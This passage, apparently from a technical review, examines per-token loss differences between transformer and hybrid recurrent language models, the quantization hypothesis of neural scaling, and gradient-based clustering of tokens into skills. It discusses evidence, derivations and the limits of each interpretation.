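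*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out that the theory assumes an idealised form of attention and a model that writes no intermediate steps. The theorems also concern inputs of any length, whereas ordinary text may rarely require long chains of ordered updates. They suggest which tokens to examine, but not how large the gap on those tokens should be.

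### How closely the two models match

Li and Merrill describe the two models as closely matched in data and training recipe. The report by Merrill and colleagues lists several differences besides the recurrent layers:

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.8 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 30 |
| Three of every four layers | sliding-window attention | Gated DeltaNet |
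| Pretraining data | Olmo 3 7B mix | improved mix from Olmo 3 32B |
| Learning-rate schedule | piecewise | cosine |
| Extension to long texts | YaRN | DroPE |
| Observed loss (nats) | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Sliding-window attention reaches back only a limited distance, here 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaces only the sliding-window layers with recurrent ones, so both models keep full attention in every fourth layer. The comparison is therefore between recurrence and local attention, in models that can both attend to distant text.

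The overall gap is only about 0.03 nats, so better data or a different schedule could account for part of it. But Merrill and colleagues saw similar trends early in training when they gave the hybrid the 7B data mix, and in smaller runs with identical data the hybrid still had the lower loss. Much of the average advantage is therefore probably architectural. A difference of 0.01 nats between two kinds of word is harder to attribute to architecture, because a change of data mix could easily favour one of them.

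The methods for extending the models to long texts also differ. YaRN rescales the information about token positions that attention layers use, and DroPE removes it. On a long-context benchmark at 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 with YaRN and 85.0 with DroPE. At 8,000 tokens, close to the length Li and Merrill used, the scores were 91.3 and 89.8, so this difference probably matters less for their results.

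### Content words and function words

Li and Merrill ran both models on prose, Python, HTML and LaTeX in sequences of 8,192 tokens. They used an automatic tagger to label the prose by part of speech. They counted nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs as content words, and determiners, prepositions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs as function words.

The hybrid's mean advantage was 61% larger on content words (0.0384 nats) than on function words (0.0238 nats). But the hybrid was better in most categories, so much of its lead looks like general improvement. In code and markup, its larger gains were on identifiers, strings, comments, attribute values and the readable text of web pages.

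Content words also tend to be rarer and harder to predict, which could produce the difference by itself. To check this, Li and Merrill fitted a linear regression to the gap on each prose token:

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta_i \sim{}& \text{domain}_i + \text{category}_i + \text{place in word}_i + \text{place in text}_i \\ &+ \bar\ell_i + \bar\ell_i^{\,2} + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\text{copy}_{k,i} + \log\text{distance}_i + \log\text{frequency}_i .\end{aligned}$$

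$\bar\ell_i$ is the mean loss on the token, used as a measure of its difficulty, and the squared term allows the effect of difficulty to be nonlinear. The first copy term marks a token that has already appeared in the text, and the others mark tokens that complete a repeated sequence of two to four tokens. Distance is how far back the token last occurred. The coefficient on category estimates how much the gap differs between categories when the other features are equal.

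The hybrid's advantage remained above its overall average on content words and below it on function words, so frequency or difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. Individual categories of function words varied more. Auxiliaries, pronouns, "to" and words such as "which" were among the least favourable to the hybrid, but the "there" of "there is" was unusually favourable.

The regression can only adjust for features in the formula. Its categories don't distinguish between two nouns that are equally frequent and equally hard to predict, even if predicting one depends on a fact about the world and predicting the other depends on who is holding the book in a story.

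### How much a small word class leaves to gain

Li and Merrill give a further reason for content words to show larger gaps. Suppose we already know that the next token belongs to a class $\tau$, which contains $|\mathcal{V}_\tau|$ different tokens. Let $p^\star_\tau$ be the true distribution within the class given all the preceding text, and let $p_{\phi,\tau}$ be the best prediction possible from some summary $\phi$ of that text. The predictor can always ignore the summary and give every member of the class the same probability. Its excess loss is therefore at most that of the uniform distribution $U_\tau$:

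$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^\star_\tau \,\|\, p_{\phi,\tau}) \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^\star_\tau \,\|\, U_\tau) = \ln|\mathcal{V}_\tau| - H(p^\star_\tau) \;\le\; \ln|\mathcal{V}_\tau| .$$

No richer summary could reduce the loss by more than this excess, which is at most 0.69 nats for a class of two tokens, 4.6 for a hundred and 9.9 for twenty thousand. Open classes such as nouns leave more room for improvement from any better use of context, whether that means tracking a story, knowing more facts or recognising the topic. We would therefore expect a generally better model to show a larger gap on content words, so such a gap is weak evidence for state tracking.

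In the data, categories with more distinct tokens tended to favour the hybrid more, though the slope was modest after controls. For a class of a hundred function words, the bound allows a saving of 4.6 nats, nearly two hundred times the observed gap of 0.0238. So the bound makes a smaller gap on function words unsurprising, but it doesn't explain the gap's size.

It also leaves out part of the loss. A model has to predict what kind of token comes next as well as which member of the class it is:

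$$-\ln p(x) = -\ln p(\tau) - \ln p(x \mid \tau).$$

The bound limits only the last term. The class containing the "there" of "there is" has hardly any other words, so almost all of the hybrid's gain on this word must come from predicting when such a phrase begins. Li and Merrill suggest that whether a writer begins one depends on the state of the discourse, since the phrase often introduces something new. Reporting the two terms separately for nouns would show whether the hybrid is better at predicting that a noun comes next or at predicting which noun it is.

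### Brackets and repeated spans

Opening and closing brackets both belong to tiny classes, so class size can't explain a difference between them. In all seven domains that Li and Merrill compared, the hybrid's advantage was larger on opening brackets than on closing ones. Attention can find in the text what a closing bracket completes, whereas an opening bracket begins something new. Li and Merrill call closing delimiters "transformer-favored" in their conclusion, but in natural text the hybrid still led on them, by a smaller margin.

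The advantage also shrank on repeated text. Li and Merrill measured the gap on tokens that complete repeated sequences of one to 16 tokens, such as the last token in "a b c d a b c", which completes a repeated sequence of three. The gap fell quickly towards zero as the sequences got longer. In a version of the regression with all 16 lengths, repetition shifted the gap towards the transformer at every length, though the estimates for long sequences were uncertain because such sequences are rare.

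A gap near zero could mean that both models copy equally well, as one would expect when both have full attention layers. It could also mean that the tokens are so easy to predict that both models do well on them. If both give the right token a probability of at least 0.98, their losses can differ by at most about 0.02 nats. Neither explanation implies that the transformer is better at copying. Comparing two models that both have attention also cannot show what attention contributes.

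### Probes with a controlled distance

A token's part of speech does not determine what a model needs to predict it, so Li and Merrill also wrote short templates in which they knew where the relevant information was. They varied the distance between that information and the scored token from 32 to 1,024 tokens by inserting other text.

| Probe | Earlier text | Scored token | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
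| Pronoun memory | A man and a woman with different roles | "he" or "she" for one role | Hybrid |
| Entity tracking | Two people of the same gender with different attributes | The name that goes with one attribute | Hybrid |
| Structural closure | An opening bracket or tag | The matching closing token | Transformer |

For pronouns and names, the score was the margin

$$m = \ln p(\text{right token}) - \ln p(\text{wrong token}),$$

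and a model counted as correct if $m$ was positive. The hybrid usually did better on pronouns. On names it stayed above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances. The transformer had a lower loss on closing tokens at every distance. Since all three probes depend on earlier text, distance alone cannot explain why the better model changes.

Li and Merrill interpret the probes as support for the idea that recurrent layers help a model maintain and query a state. The entity probe is less closely related to the theory than this interpretation suggests, because the people's attributes never change. The model only has to store two pairings and retrieve one, which is closer to associative recall than to applying updates in order, and the theory doesn't predict that transformers are worse at recall. Accuracy below chance also suggests a systematic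 preference for the wrong name, such as a tendency to choose whichever came last. A better probe would swap the two people's attributes several times before asking about them.

The theory does not clearly predict the transformer's lead on closing tokens either, since a hybrid's attention layers can also match brackets. The transformer may lead because all of its layers can attend to an opening bracket 1,024 tokens back, while only a quarter of the hybrid's layers can. The scoring also differs, because the loss on a closing token depends partly on whether the model expects anything to close at that point, and measuring the margin between two candidates would mostly remove that effect.

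A similar difference in scoring may explain why the hybrid had the advantage on pronouns in the probe, though pronouns were among its weaker categories in prose. The probe tests only the choice between "he" and "she". In ordinary text, the model must also predict whether the writer will use a pronoun or a name, and often only one person is being discussed.

The strongest evidence against state tracking as the source of the hybrid's advantage comes from Merrill and colleagues. They trained hybrids without the sign reversal that their small models had needed for long series of updates. At a billion parameters, these hybrids scored 0.667 bits per byte on a set of maths, code and question-answering tasks, compared with 0.669 for the standard hybrid and 0.682 for the transformer. The hybrid therefore kept its lead over the transformer without being able to track swaps reliably. Merrill and colleagues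 acknowledge that this may conflict with the theory, and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may help in another way or retain some extra expressive power without sign reversal. Running Li and Merrill's token comparison on the two hybrids would show whether sign reversal matters for particular tokens even though it barely affects the average.

### Equal averages with opposite strengths

To see what a model loses without any attention, Li and Merrill used the three 1-billion-parameter development models, a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent network, all trained on matched data. They computed the usual validation loss and two filtered losses, which average over selected tokens only:

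| Tokens included | Result |
|---|---|
| All | Transformer and recurrent model roughly equal, especially late in training; largest transformer–hybrid gap about 0.06 nats |
| Ten parts of speech that most favoured the 7B hybrid, without repeats | Hybrid best, recurrent model next, transformer worst; largest transformer–hybrid gap about 0.12 nats |
| Tokens completing a repeated five-token sequence | Recurrent model 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse than both others |

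The filtered losses separate two models whose average losses are similar. Li and Merrill recommend adding them to ordinary validation, which takes little extra compute because it reuses losses that researchers already calculate. Filtering doubles the gap from 0.06 to 0.12 nats, which is encouraging because Li and Merrill chose the parts of speech on one pair of models and tested them on others. But a gap in nats tends to be larger where the loss itself is larger, and averaging over fewer tokens adds noise. A filter helps choose between architectures only if it widens the gap by more than the variation between repeated training runs, which these single runs don't measure.

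The content-word filter also removes more than simple copying. It excludes tokens that complete a repeated sequence of up to four tokens, and Li and Merrill define these sequences to include a single repeated token. Taken literally, the filter keeps only the first appearance of each token. It would exclude a choice between two people already named in the story, which is what their entity probe tests.

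Parameter count may explain some of the gap. In their scaling study, Merrill and colleagues gave each architecture the same layers, heads and width, which leaves recurrent models with more parameters. At the 7B scale, a hybrid with all 32 heads would have had 7.7 billion parameters, compared with the transformer's 6.8 billion. If the development runs did the same, the recurrent model and the hybrid had a slight advantage on every slice. That advantage couldn't explain why the recurrent model was worse on repeated sequences.

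*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* found the same kind of split in models with about 340 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens. One of them, the recurrent model Kimi Delta Attention, had a loss 0.12 nats higher than ordinary attention on rare repeated word pairs and 0.02 nats lower on all other tokens. Those pairs made up only 1.7% of the text, so Kimi Delta Attention's average loss was about 0.018 nats lower.

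The paper then separated two things that repeated pairs combine, namely that the word has occurred before and that the same token came before it. The table gives the recurrent model's loss minus that of attention, so positive numbers favour attention:

| Rare token | Up to 511 tokens since first mention | 512 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Second mention, after a new token | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Second mention, after the same token | +0.13 | +0.52 |

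The recurrent model was 0.06 nats better at the word's first mention, when there was nothing to copy. If it were generally weak on rare words, it would have done worse there, and if it generally failed to remember distant words, both rows of the last column would have been affected. The large gap appears where the previous token is an exact cue, so it is a much more specific fingerprint of lookup than the content-word result is of state tracking.

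Even so, the gap depends on how the models are trained, not only on their architecture. When the researchers put more weight on recall during the last 20% of training, the recurrent models caught up with normally trained attention models on distant repeated pairs, but became slightly worse at general language modelling.

### What the recurrent layers contribute

Li and Merrill's evidence from natural text is correlational and not tied to any layer or head, so the same loss gaps could have other explanations. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) proposes that recurrent layers are good at knowledge and very short contexts, while attention is needed to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back. Its experiments motivate this explanation but don't test it.

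Better knowledge in the hybrid would also produce larger gains on content words, especially on their first appearance. This explanation would fit the benchmark results of Merrill and colleagues, where the hybrid kept its gains on knowledge tasks through later training but fell behind the transformer on long mathematical reasoning. It would not explain the results on the pronoun and name probes, where the answer depends on the prompt. To separate the explanations in natural text, one could compare nouns that complete a well-known fact with nouns that depend on an earlier event in the same story.

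Interventions inside other hybrids suggest that even retrieval depends on both recurrent and attention layers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the ability to answer appeared abruptly at one attention layer. They then took two prompts with the same list but different questions. At the final position only, they copied the output of the recurrent layers just before that attention layer from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question.

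The recurrent layers determined what the attention layer searched for. Removing them cut the attention layer's weight on the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, although later attention layers still recovered the answer. So neither a low loss on a retrieved word nor the near-zero gap between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on repeated text can be credited to attention alone.

It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary copying. In the prompts of Zeng and colleagues, the key appears several tokens before the answer, so some part of the model must carry it to the final position. In a repeated phrase, the current token serves as the key, so attention may need much less help from the recurrent layers to find what followed it last time.

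## Loss on single tokens as models grow, and the quanta hypothesis

Models in one family can share an architecture, a tokenizer and training data and differ only in size. The larger ones usually have a lower average loss, which falls roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the number of parameters lowers it by about the same percentage. This scaling law does not explain what a larger model computes that a smaller one does not. The larger model may have all the smaller one's skills plus some new ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed this idea into a theory and compared it with the losses of seven models on single tokens. If they are right, a sudden drop in a token's loss at some model size could mean that models of that size have gained one particular skill.

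### From three assumptions to a power law

The quantization hypothesis has three parts:

1. Problems such as predicting text break down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, the quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the average loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. Well-trained models learn them in that order, and larger models get further down the list.
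3. The frequencies with which text requires the quanta follow a power law.

To derive a scaling law, suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that it depends on the $k$-th with probability

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \zeta(\alpha+1) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

The constant $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from $b$ to $a$, with the same two values for every quantum. The mean loss of a model that has learned the first $n$ is then

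$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k .$$

The last sum is the fraction of tokens whose quantum the model has not learned. For large $n$, an integral approximates it well:

$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

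Doubling $n$ therefore multiplies the excess loss by $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha = 0.4$ and $b - a = 1$ nat, the excess loss is 0.128 nats with 100 quanta and 0.097 nats with 200, a 24% drop. The first hundred quanta remove 0.872 nats and the second hundred only 0.031, because predicting text requires the second hundred much less often.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size, and the excess loss falls as a power of size with the same exponent $\alpha$. Michaud and colleagues also assume that a model needs at least $\tau$ examples of a quantum to learn it. With $D$ training examples, the last quantum learned satisfies $D p_n = \tau$, so $n$ grows as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ and the excess loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. The excess loss falls with the same exponent in training steps as in data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional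 to its frequency.

Using the same $a$ and $b$ for every quantum is convenient but not essential. If a model relies only on a quantum's frequency before learning it, so that $b_k = -\ln p_k$, and reaches zero loss afterwards, the loss still follows a power law, with a logarithmic correction.

### Sudden drops under a smooth average

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to satisfy it. In their multitask sparse parity problem, each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is 1, and its position selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among the last 100 bits, and the network must predict whether the number of ones at those positions is odd or even. Subtask frequencies follow the power law above with $\alpha = 0.4$.

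A network that has not learned a subtask can only guess, which gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. In training, the loss on each subtask stays on a plateau and then drops towards zero, at different times for different subtasks. The mean loss falls smoothly because most of these drops change it very little. Learning the most common subtask, which makes up about 35% of the inputs, lowers the mean by 0.24 nats. An equally sudden drop on the hundredth most common, which makes up about 0.05%, lowers it by only 0.0004 nats.

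The same thing happened when the researchers varied the network width from 10 to 500 neurons, or the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. Each subtask had a rough threshold below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded.

The measured exponents did not match the theory exactly. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to rare subtasks being learned sooner than expected, in a time proportional to $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$. But using 0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to 0.35. Part of the remaining difference may arise because there are only 500 subtasks, so the loss reaches zero once a network has learned them all. The experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a smooth scaling law when the data consists of separate tasks, but not whether ordinary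 text has this structure.

### Per-token losses in seven Pythia models

For text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the vectors that represent tokens. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens from the Pile's test set. The mean losses of the six smaller models follow a power law with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. The largest model departs from the trend, so the researchers left it out of the fit.

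An exponent of 0.083 means that doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5.6%. If it is also the $\alpha$ of the theory, halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta, compared with fewer than six times as many in the parity problem. But the theory concerns loss above the floor $a$, while the fitted power law describes the mean loss, which includes that floor. If half of the mean loss is unavoidable, the excess falls by about twice the percentage that the mean does, and $\alpha$ is nearer 0.17. We therefore can't reliably infer from 0.083 how often text requires each quantum.

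The training curves provide another check. With $\alpha = 0.083$, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.077 for training steps, but the measured exponents for Pythia were between 0.037 and 0.06. The parity networks had higher exponents than predicted.

Losses near zero are by far the most common on single tokens, and larger models reach them on more tokens. These tokens add almost nothing to the mean loss. Most of the mean comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), where the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024.

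These tokens may not account for most of the loss gap between two model sizes, because part of their loss is the entropy of the text, which is the same for both models.

In the parity problem, losses cluster around two values, one for learned subtasks and one for unlearned ones. Michaud and colleagues found no such pair of clusters in text. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the loss before and after learning can vary from token to token. One skill might lower the loss on a surname from 9 nats to 0.1, and another might lower the loss on "of" from 3 nats to 1. Pooling thousands of such pairs would blur any clusters.

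### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

Michaud and colleagues then plotted each token's loss against model size. On some tokens the loss drops at a single size, but more typically it improves at several. They call a token monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. On this reading most tokens are polygenic, to varying degrees. The researchers show extreme examples of both kinds but give no proportions.

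The derivation above assumed that all tokens are monogenic, but it can also hold for polygenic ones if the effects of quanta on loss add up. A quantum that lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on each of two tokens reduces the mean as much as one that lowers it by 1 nat on a single token. So the power law only requires the total benefit of each quantum to fall at the right rate down the list.

Effects aren't always additive, though. In "48 + 76 = 124", predicting the middle digit requires both adding the tens and carrying from the units. A model that can do only one of these will usually predict the wrong digit. The value of each skill then depends on whether the model has the other, so no single order of usefulness holds for every model.

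Polygenic tokens also make the hypothesis hard to refute. A sum of enough small steps can approximate any smoothly falling curve, so a smooth curve can always count as evidence of many quanta. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They add that a smooth underlying process might explain gradual improvement more simply.

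### What a sudden drop can establish

If a token's loss is 5 nats in the three smallest models and 0.5 nats in the four larger ones, the larger models may have gained a single skill that the smaller ones lack, but several other explanations fit equally well.

One is chance, because there was only one training run at each size, and two runs can differ on a token just because they started from different random weights. Suppose a token's loss is high or low at random in each of the seven models, with equal probability. In six of the 128 possible patterns, the loss is high up to some size and low at every larger size, so 4.7% of such tokens would show a perfect drop by chance. If only 1% of the 10 million tokens behaved like this, there would still be about 4,700 false drops to choose examples from.

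Michaud and colleagues raise this objection and suggest training several models of each size to see whether the mean loss on a token falls smoothly across sizes. The mean alone could be misleading, though. If half the runs at one size have learned a skill and have a loss of 0.5 nats, and the other half have not and have a loss of 5 nats, the mean is 2.75. Gradual learning could produce the same mean with every run close to 2.75, so one has to look at the losses of separate runs to tell the two apart.

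Neighbouring Pythia models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so an improvement spread over a doubling in size could look instantaneous on the curves.

Even a real drop can come from a continuous process. *Position* (2025) describes a simplified network, proposed by Nam and colleagues, in which the strength of each skill follows an S-shaped curve during training. The simplest equation for such a curve is

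$$\frac{ds}{dt} = r\,s\,(1-s),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the skill and $r$ sets the speed. Starting from a strength of one in a million, 73% of the time needed to reach 90% passes before the strength reaches 10%. It then rises from 10% to 90% in the remaining 27%. The same smooth rule applies throughout, but anyone watching the loss would see a long plateau and then a rapid fall.

Loss can also drop after a period of learning that had no visible effect on it. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that models gradually build up internal features before they suddenly master the whole task. The drop shows when those features became useful for the output, which may be long after most of them formed.

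A similar problem arises when a token needs several skills at once. In the addition example, the loss on the middle digit may fall only when the model learns to carry, even though it learned to add single digits much earlier. The token would look monogenic despite needing both. Wang and colleagues build this into their account of why some tokens are learned late. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of regularities needed to predict token $x$, its learning time is approximately that of the last one:

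$$\tau(x) \approx \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}(x)} \tau(r).$$

So a sudden drop in a token's loss identifies at most the last mechanism the model needed to predict that token. It doesn't show that the prediction depends on that mechanism alone, or that the mechanism itself appeared suddenly.

### Learning times across more than a hundred runs

Wang and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether the loss on individual tokens has localised drops. They compared the same tokens in three training runs with different random seeds. In the cases they show, a given token's loss dropped at a similar point in each run, so those drops are unlikely to be due to chance. However, this evidence concerns drops during training, not drops as model size increases.

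Besides following tokens through training, they trained 50 models on between 1 and 35 billion tokens, and 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each. On every axis, they fitted the curve

$$\ell_i(x) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + d_i\,\big[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(x-\tau_i))\big].$$

Here $x$ is the number of steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The loss of token $i$ falls by $d_i$ around the point $\tau_i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets how abruptly. The loss falls early for most tokens and later for progressively fewer, and the learning times $\tau_i$ roughly follow a power law. Wang and colleagues then gave every token the same average shape of drop, so that tokens differed only in timing. This still reproduced the rate at which the mean loss falls with steps, data and model size.

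The result is better evidence for local changes under a smooth average than for discrete skills, because the formula gives each token exactly one drop. A token that improves in three stages, or slowly across the whole range, also gets a single, wider curve. Wang and colleagues use the formula to extract the main drop from noisy data and don't claim that it describes the exact dynamics. A good match to the mean loss doesn't show that each token has only one drop, since errors on individual tokens can cancel in the average. So the result doesn't contradict the finding that most Pythia tokens improve at several sizes.

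The median drop is also modest, at 0.815. In nats, that makes a token about 2.3 times as probable, which is far from the change between guessing and knowing in the parity problem. A more direct test of discreteness could fit each token's loss with one step, several steps and a smooth decline, then check which fit best predicts the token's loss in a new run.

The order of learning agrees better with the hypothesis. Loss tends to drop earlier on frequent tokens than on rare ones. It also drops earlier on tokens that a model can predict from a short stretch of preceding text than on those that need more, and earlier on general prose than on code. A late drop is therefore poor evidence about which mechanism is responsible, because predicting the token may depend on a rare word, a distant clue or a difficult calculation.

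Wang and colleagues also changed the frequencies directly, in synthetic arithmetic problems with ten difficulty levels. When all levels were equally common, the mean loss fell almost in a straight line rather than as a power law. In later runs, they resumed training partway through and raised the share of a chosen set of problems by ten percentage points. The model reached its target 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast, depending on when training resumed. Loss on individual problems dropped earlier but not more steeply. This is good causal evidence that frequency affects when a model learns something, at least in a task with clearly separate difficulty levels.

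### Skills that compete or build on each other

The original theory treats quanta as independent and orders them by frequency alone. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Michaud co-wrote, shows that even unrelated skills can affect when each other is learned. The researchers trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one a tenth as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times one would expect. The network began to make rapid progress on it just after it finished learning the common one, a pattern the researchers call the Domino effect.

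They trace the effect to how training adjusts the weights. One method they study moves every weight by a fixed amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The common task influences the loss much more strongly, so it determines the direction for almost every weight until the network has nearly mastered it, and then the rare task does. With plain gradient descent, where stronger influences also produce larger movements, the delay in learning the rare task grows in proportion to its rarity. Adam, the usual method for language models, behaves in a way that falls between these two.

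In a simplified version, let $u_i$ be the part of skill $i$ that the model hasn't learned, starting at 1. Leaving out a term for wasted updates, it falls as

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{p_i u_i}{\sum_j p_j u_j},$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. Adding up these equations shows that total learning proceeds at the constant rate $\eta$, and the skills compete for shares of it. Suppose one skill is 100 times as common as another. When the common skill is 99% learned, the rare one is only 4.5% learned. But the rare one then gets nearly all the learning and reaches 99% after only 1.9 times as long in total. Competition of this kind may be why the rare subtasks in the earlier parity experiment, which also used Adam, took less time than the theory predicted.

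Liu and colleagues tried skill frequencies that followed power laws with exponents of 1, 2 and 4. Skills were learned in a clean sequence only when the frequencies fell off steeply, and even then only the first few were. The Pythia results imply an exponent of about 1.08 for language, close to the shallowest they tried, so we would expect a language model to learn many of its skills at overlapping times.

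The timing of a drop in token loss therefore depends partly on what else the model is learning. Two groups of tokens may improve one after the other without sharing any part of a mechanism, because learning the first skill delayed the second. A change in the training data could also change when a drop occurs without changing the skill behind it.

Some skills depend on others, as induction heads depend on previous-token heads. Michaud and colleagues accept that a hierarchy of quanta may make more sense than a single list. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for treating skills as independent contributions, which leaves out how they combine. The survey *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that later work by Michaud and colleagues found that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow, hierarchical skill. It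 also cites evidence from language-model checkpoints that models learn component tasks before the tasks built from them. In such a hierarchy, a model may learn a prerequisite early because other skills need it, even if few tokens use it directly.

### Scaling without discrete skills

Other theories derive a power law without relying on the number of skills a model has learned. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, by Yizhou Liu, starts from the fact that language models represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the representations overlap and interfere with each other. A wider model has less interference, which makes part of its loss fall in inverse proportion to its width. Additional layers reduce error mainly by averaging, much as the mean of many noisy measurements is more accurate than a single measurement. A larger model could therefore improve on a token by representing the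 same features more cleanly, without learning anything new.

The two accounts may describe different parts of the same process. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* presents one theory that covers both the learning of discrete subtasks and the gradual approximation of a smooth function. Models might first be able to add at a certain size, and become steadily more accurate at larger sizes.

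Parameters and data can also partly substitute for each other. In the 2023 theory, they are separate limits on the number of quanta, but Michaud and colleagues note that in practice larger networks learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a version of the theory in which model size and the amount of unique data jointly determine how many quanta a model learns. A token's loss might then drop at 1 billion parameters with one dataset and at 400 million with a larger one, so the model size at which a drop occurs depends on the dataset as well as the skill.

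Per-token losses could help show whether larger models improve mainly by gaining discrete skills or by reducing interference. If growth mainly adds skills that each lower the loss on a few tokens, most of the loss gap between neighbouring model sizes should come from large gains on a small fraction of tokens. If growth mainly reduces interference, the gap should come from small gains on many tokens. The test would need several runs at each size, because random variation between runs also produces large gaps on a few tokens. Small gains on many tokens would still be compatible with discrete skills if each skill slightly improved predictions on many tokens.

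## Grouping tokens by their gradients

In the comparisons so far, researchers had to choose the slices, such as repeated word pairs, nouns or closing brackets, so a mechanism that nobody thought of has no slice. Michaud and colleagues proposed finding groups of tokens automatically, from how each token's loss depends on the model's weights. They were looking for quanta, the discrete skills in their theory, but the groups can also serve as slices.

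### Gradients and small changes in loss

The list $\theta$ contains all of a model's weights. The gradient of the loss on token $i$ is a list of the same length, $g_i = \nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta)$. Each entry gives the rate at which the token's loss rises as the corresponding weight increases.

If a model uses the same internal parts to predict two tokens, the gradients of the two tokens' losses should both have large entries for the weights in those parts, in a similar pattern. Entries for weights in parts that neither prediction uses should be near zero. If the model uses different parts for the two tokens, the large entries are for different weights and the gradients hardly overlap.

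Gradients also have a direct link to loss differences. Suppose training changes the weights by a small amount $\delta$. Call the model before the change A and the model after it B. The token-level gap is then approximately

$$\Delta_i = \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta+\delta) \approx -\,g_i\cdot\delta .$$

In an invented model with two weights, two tokens have gradients $(-4, 1)$ and $(-2, 0.5)$, and a third has $(0.2, -3)$. Raising the first weight by 0.1 lowers the loss on the first two tokens by 0.4 and 0.2 nats and raises it on the third by 0.02. The first two gradients point in the same direction, so any small change to the weights that lowers the loss on one of those tokens also lowers it on the other, and the effect on the first is twice as large.

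Real gradients are rarely so well aligned. If the angle between two gradients is $\varphi$, a small weight change in a random direction moves both losses the same way with probability $1-\varphi/\pi$. This probability is 50% for perpendicular gradients and 67% for gradients 60 degrees apart. Training doesn't move the weights in random directions, so these figures are only a guide.

The approximation fails when the weights change a lot, because the gradients change too. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 0.95, and a large change to the weights then removes the mechanism responsible, lowering the token's log odds by 5. The slope of the loss at the starting point predicts a rise of 0.25 nats, but the actual rise is 2.1. Covering a long stretch of training would require recomputing the gradient at many checkpoints and adding up the small predicted changes in loss. Two tokens whose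 gradients align at the end of training may also have improved at quite different times.

An approximation based on the difference between two models' weights fails for models from separate training runs. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every prediction the same. The difference between the weights of two separately trained models is therefore neither small nor meaningful, and it isn't defined if their architectures differ.

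### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud and colleagues call their method Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). It has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token and divide it by its length, which gives $\hat g_i$.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, $C_{ij} = \hat g_i\cdot\hat g_j$.
3. Convert it to an angular similarity, $\hat C_{ij} = 1 - \arccos(C_{ij})/\pi$, which lies between 0 and 1.
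4. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the tokens as a network with stronger links between more similar tokens, uses the network's eigenvectors to place strongly linked tokens close together, and divides them into a number of clusters that the researcher has set.

The angular similarity is the same probability as above, that a random small change moves both losses the same way.

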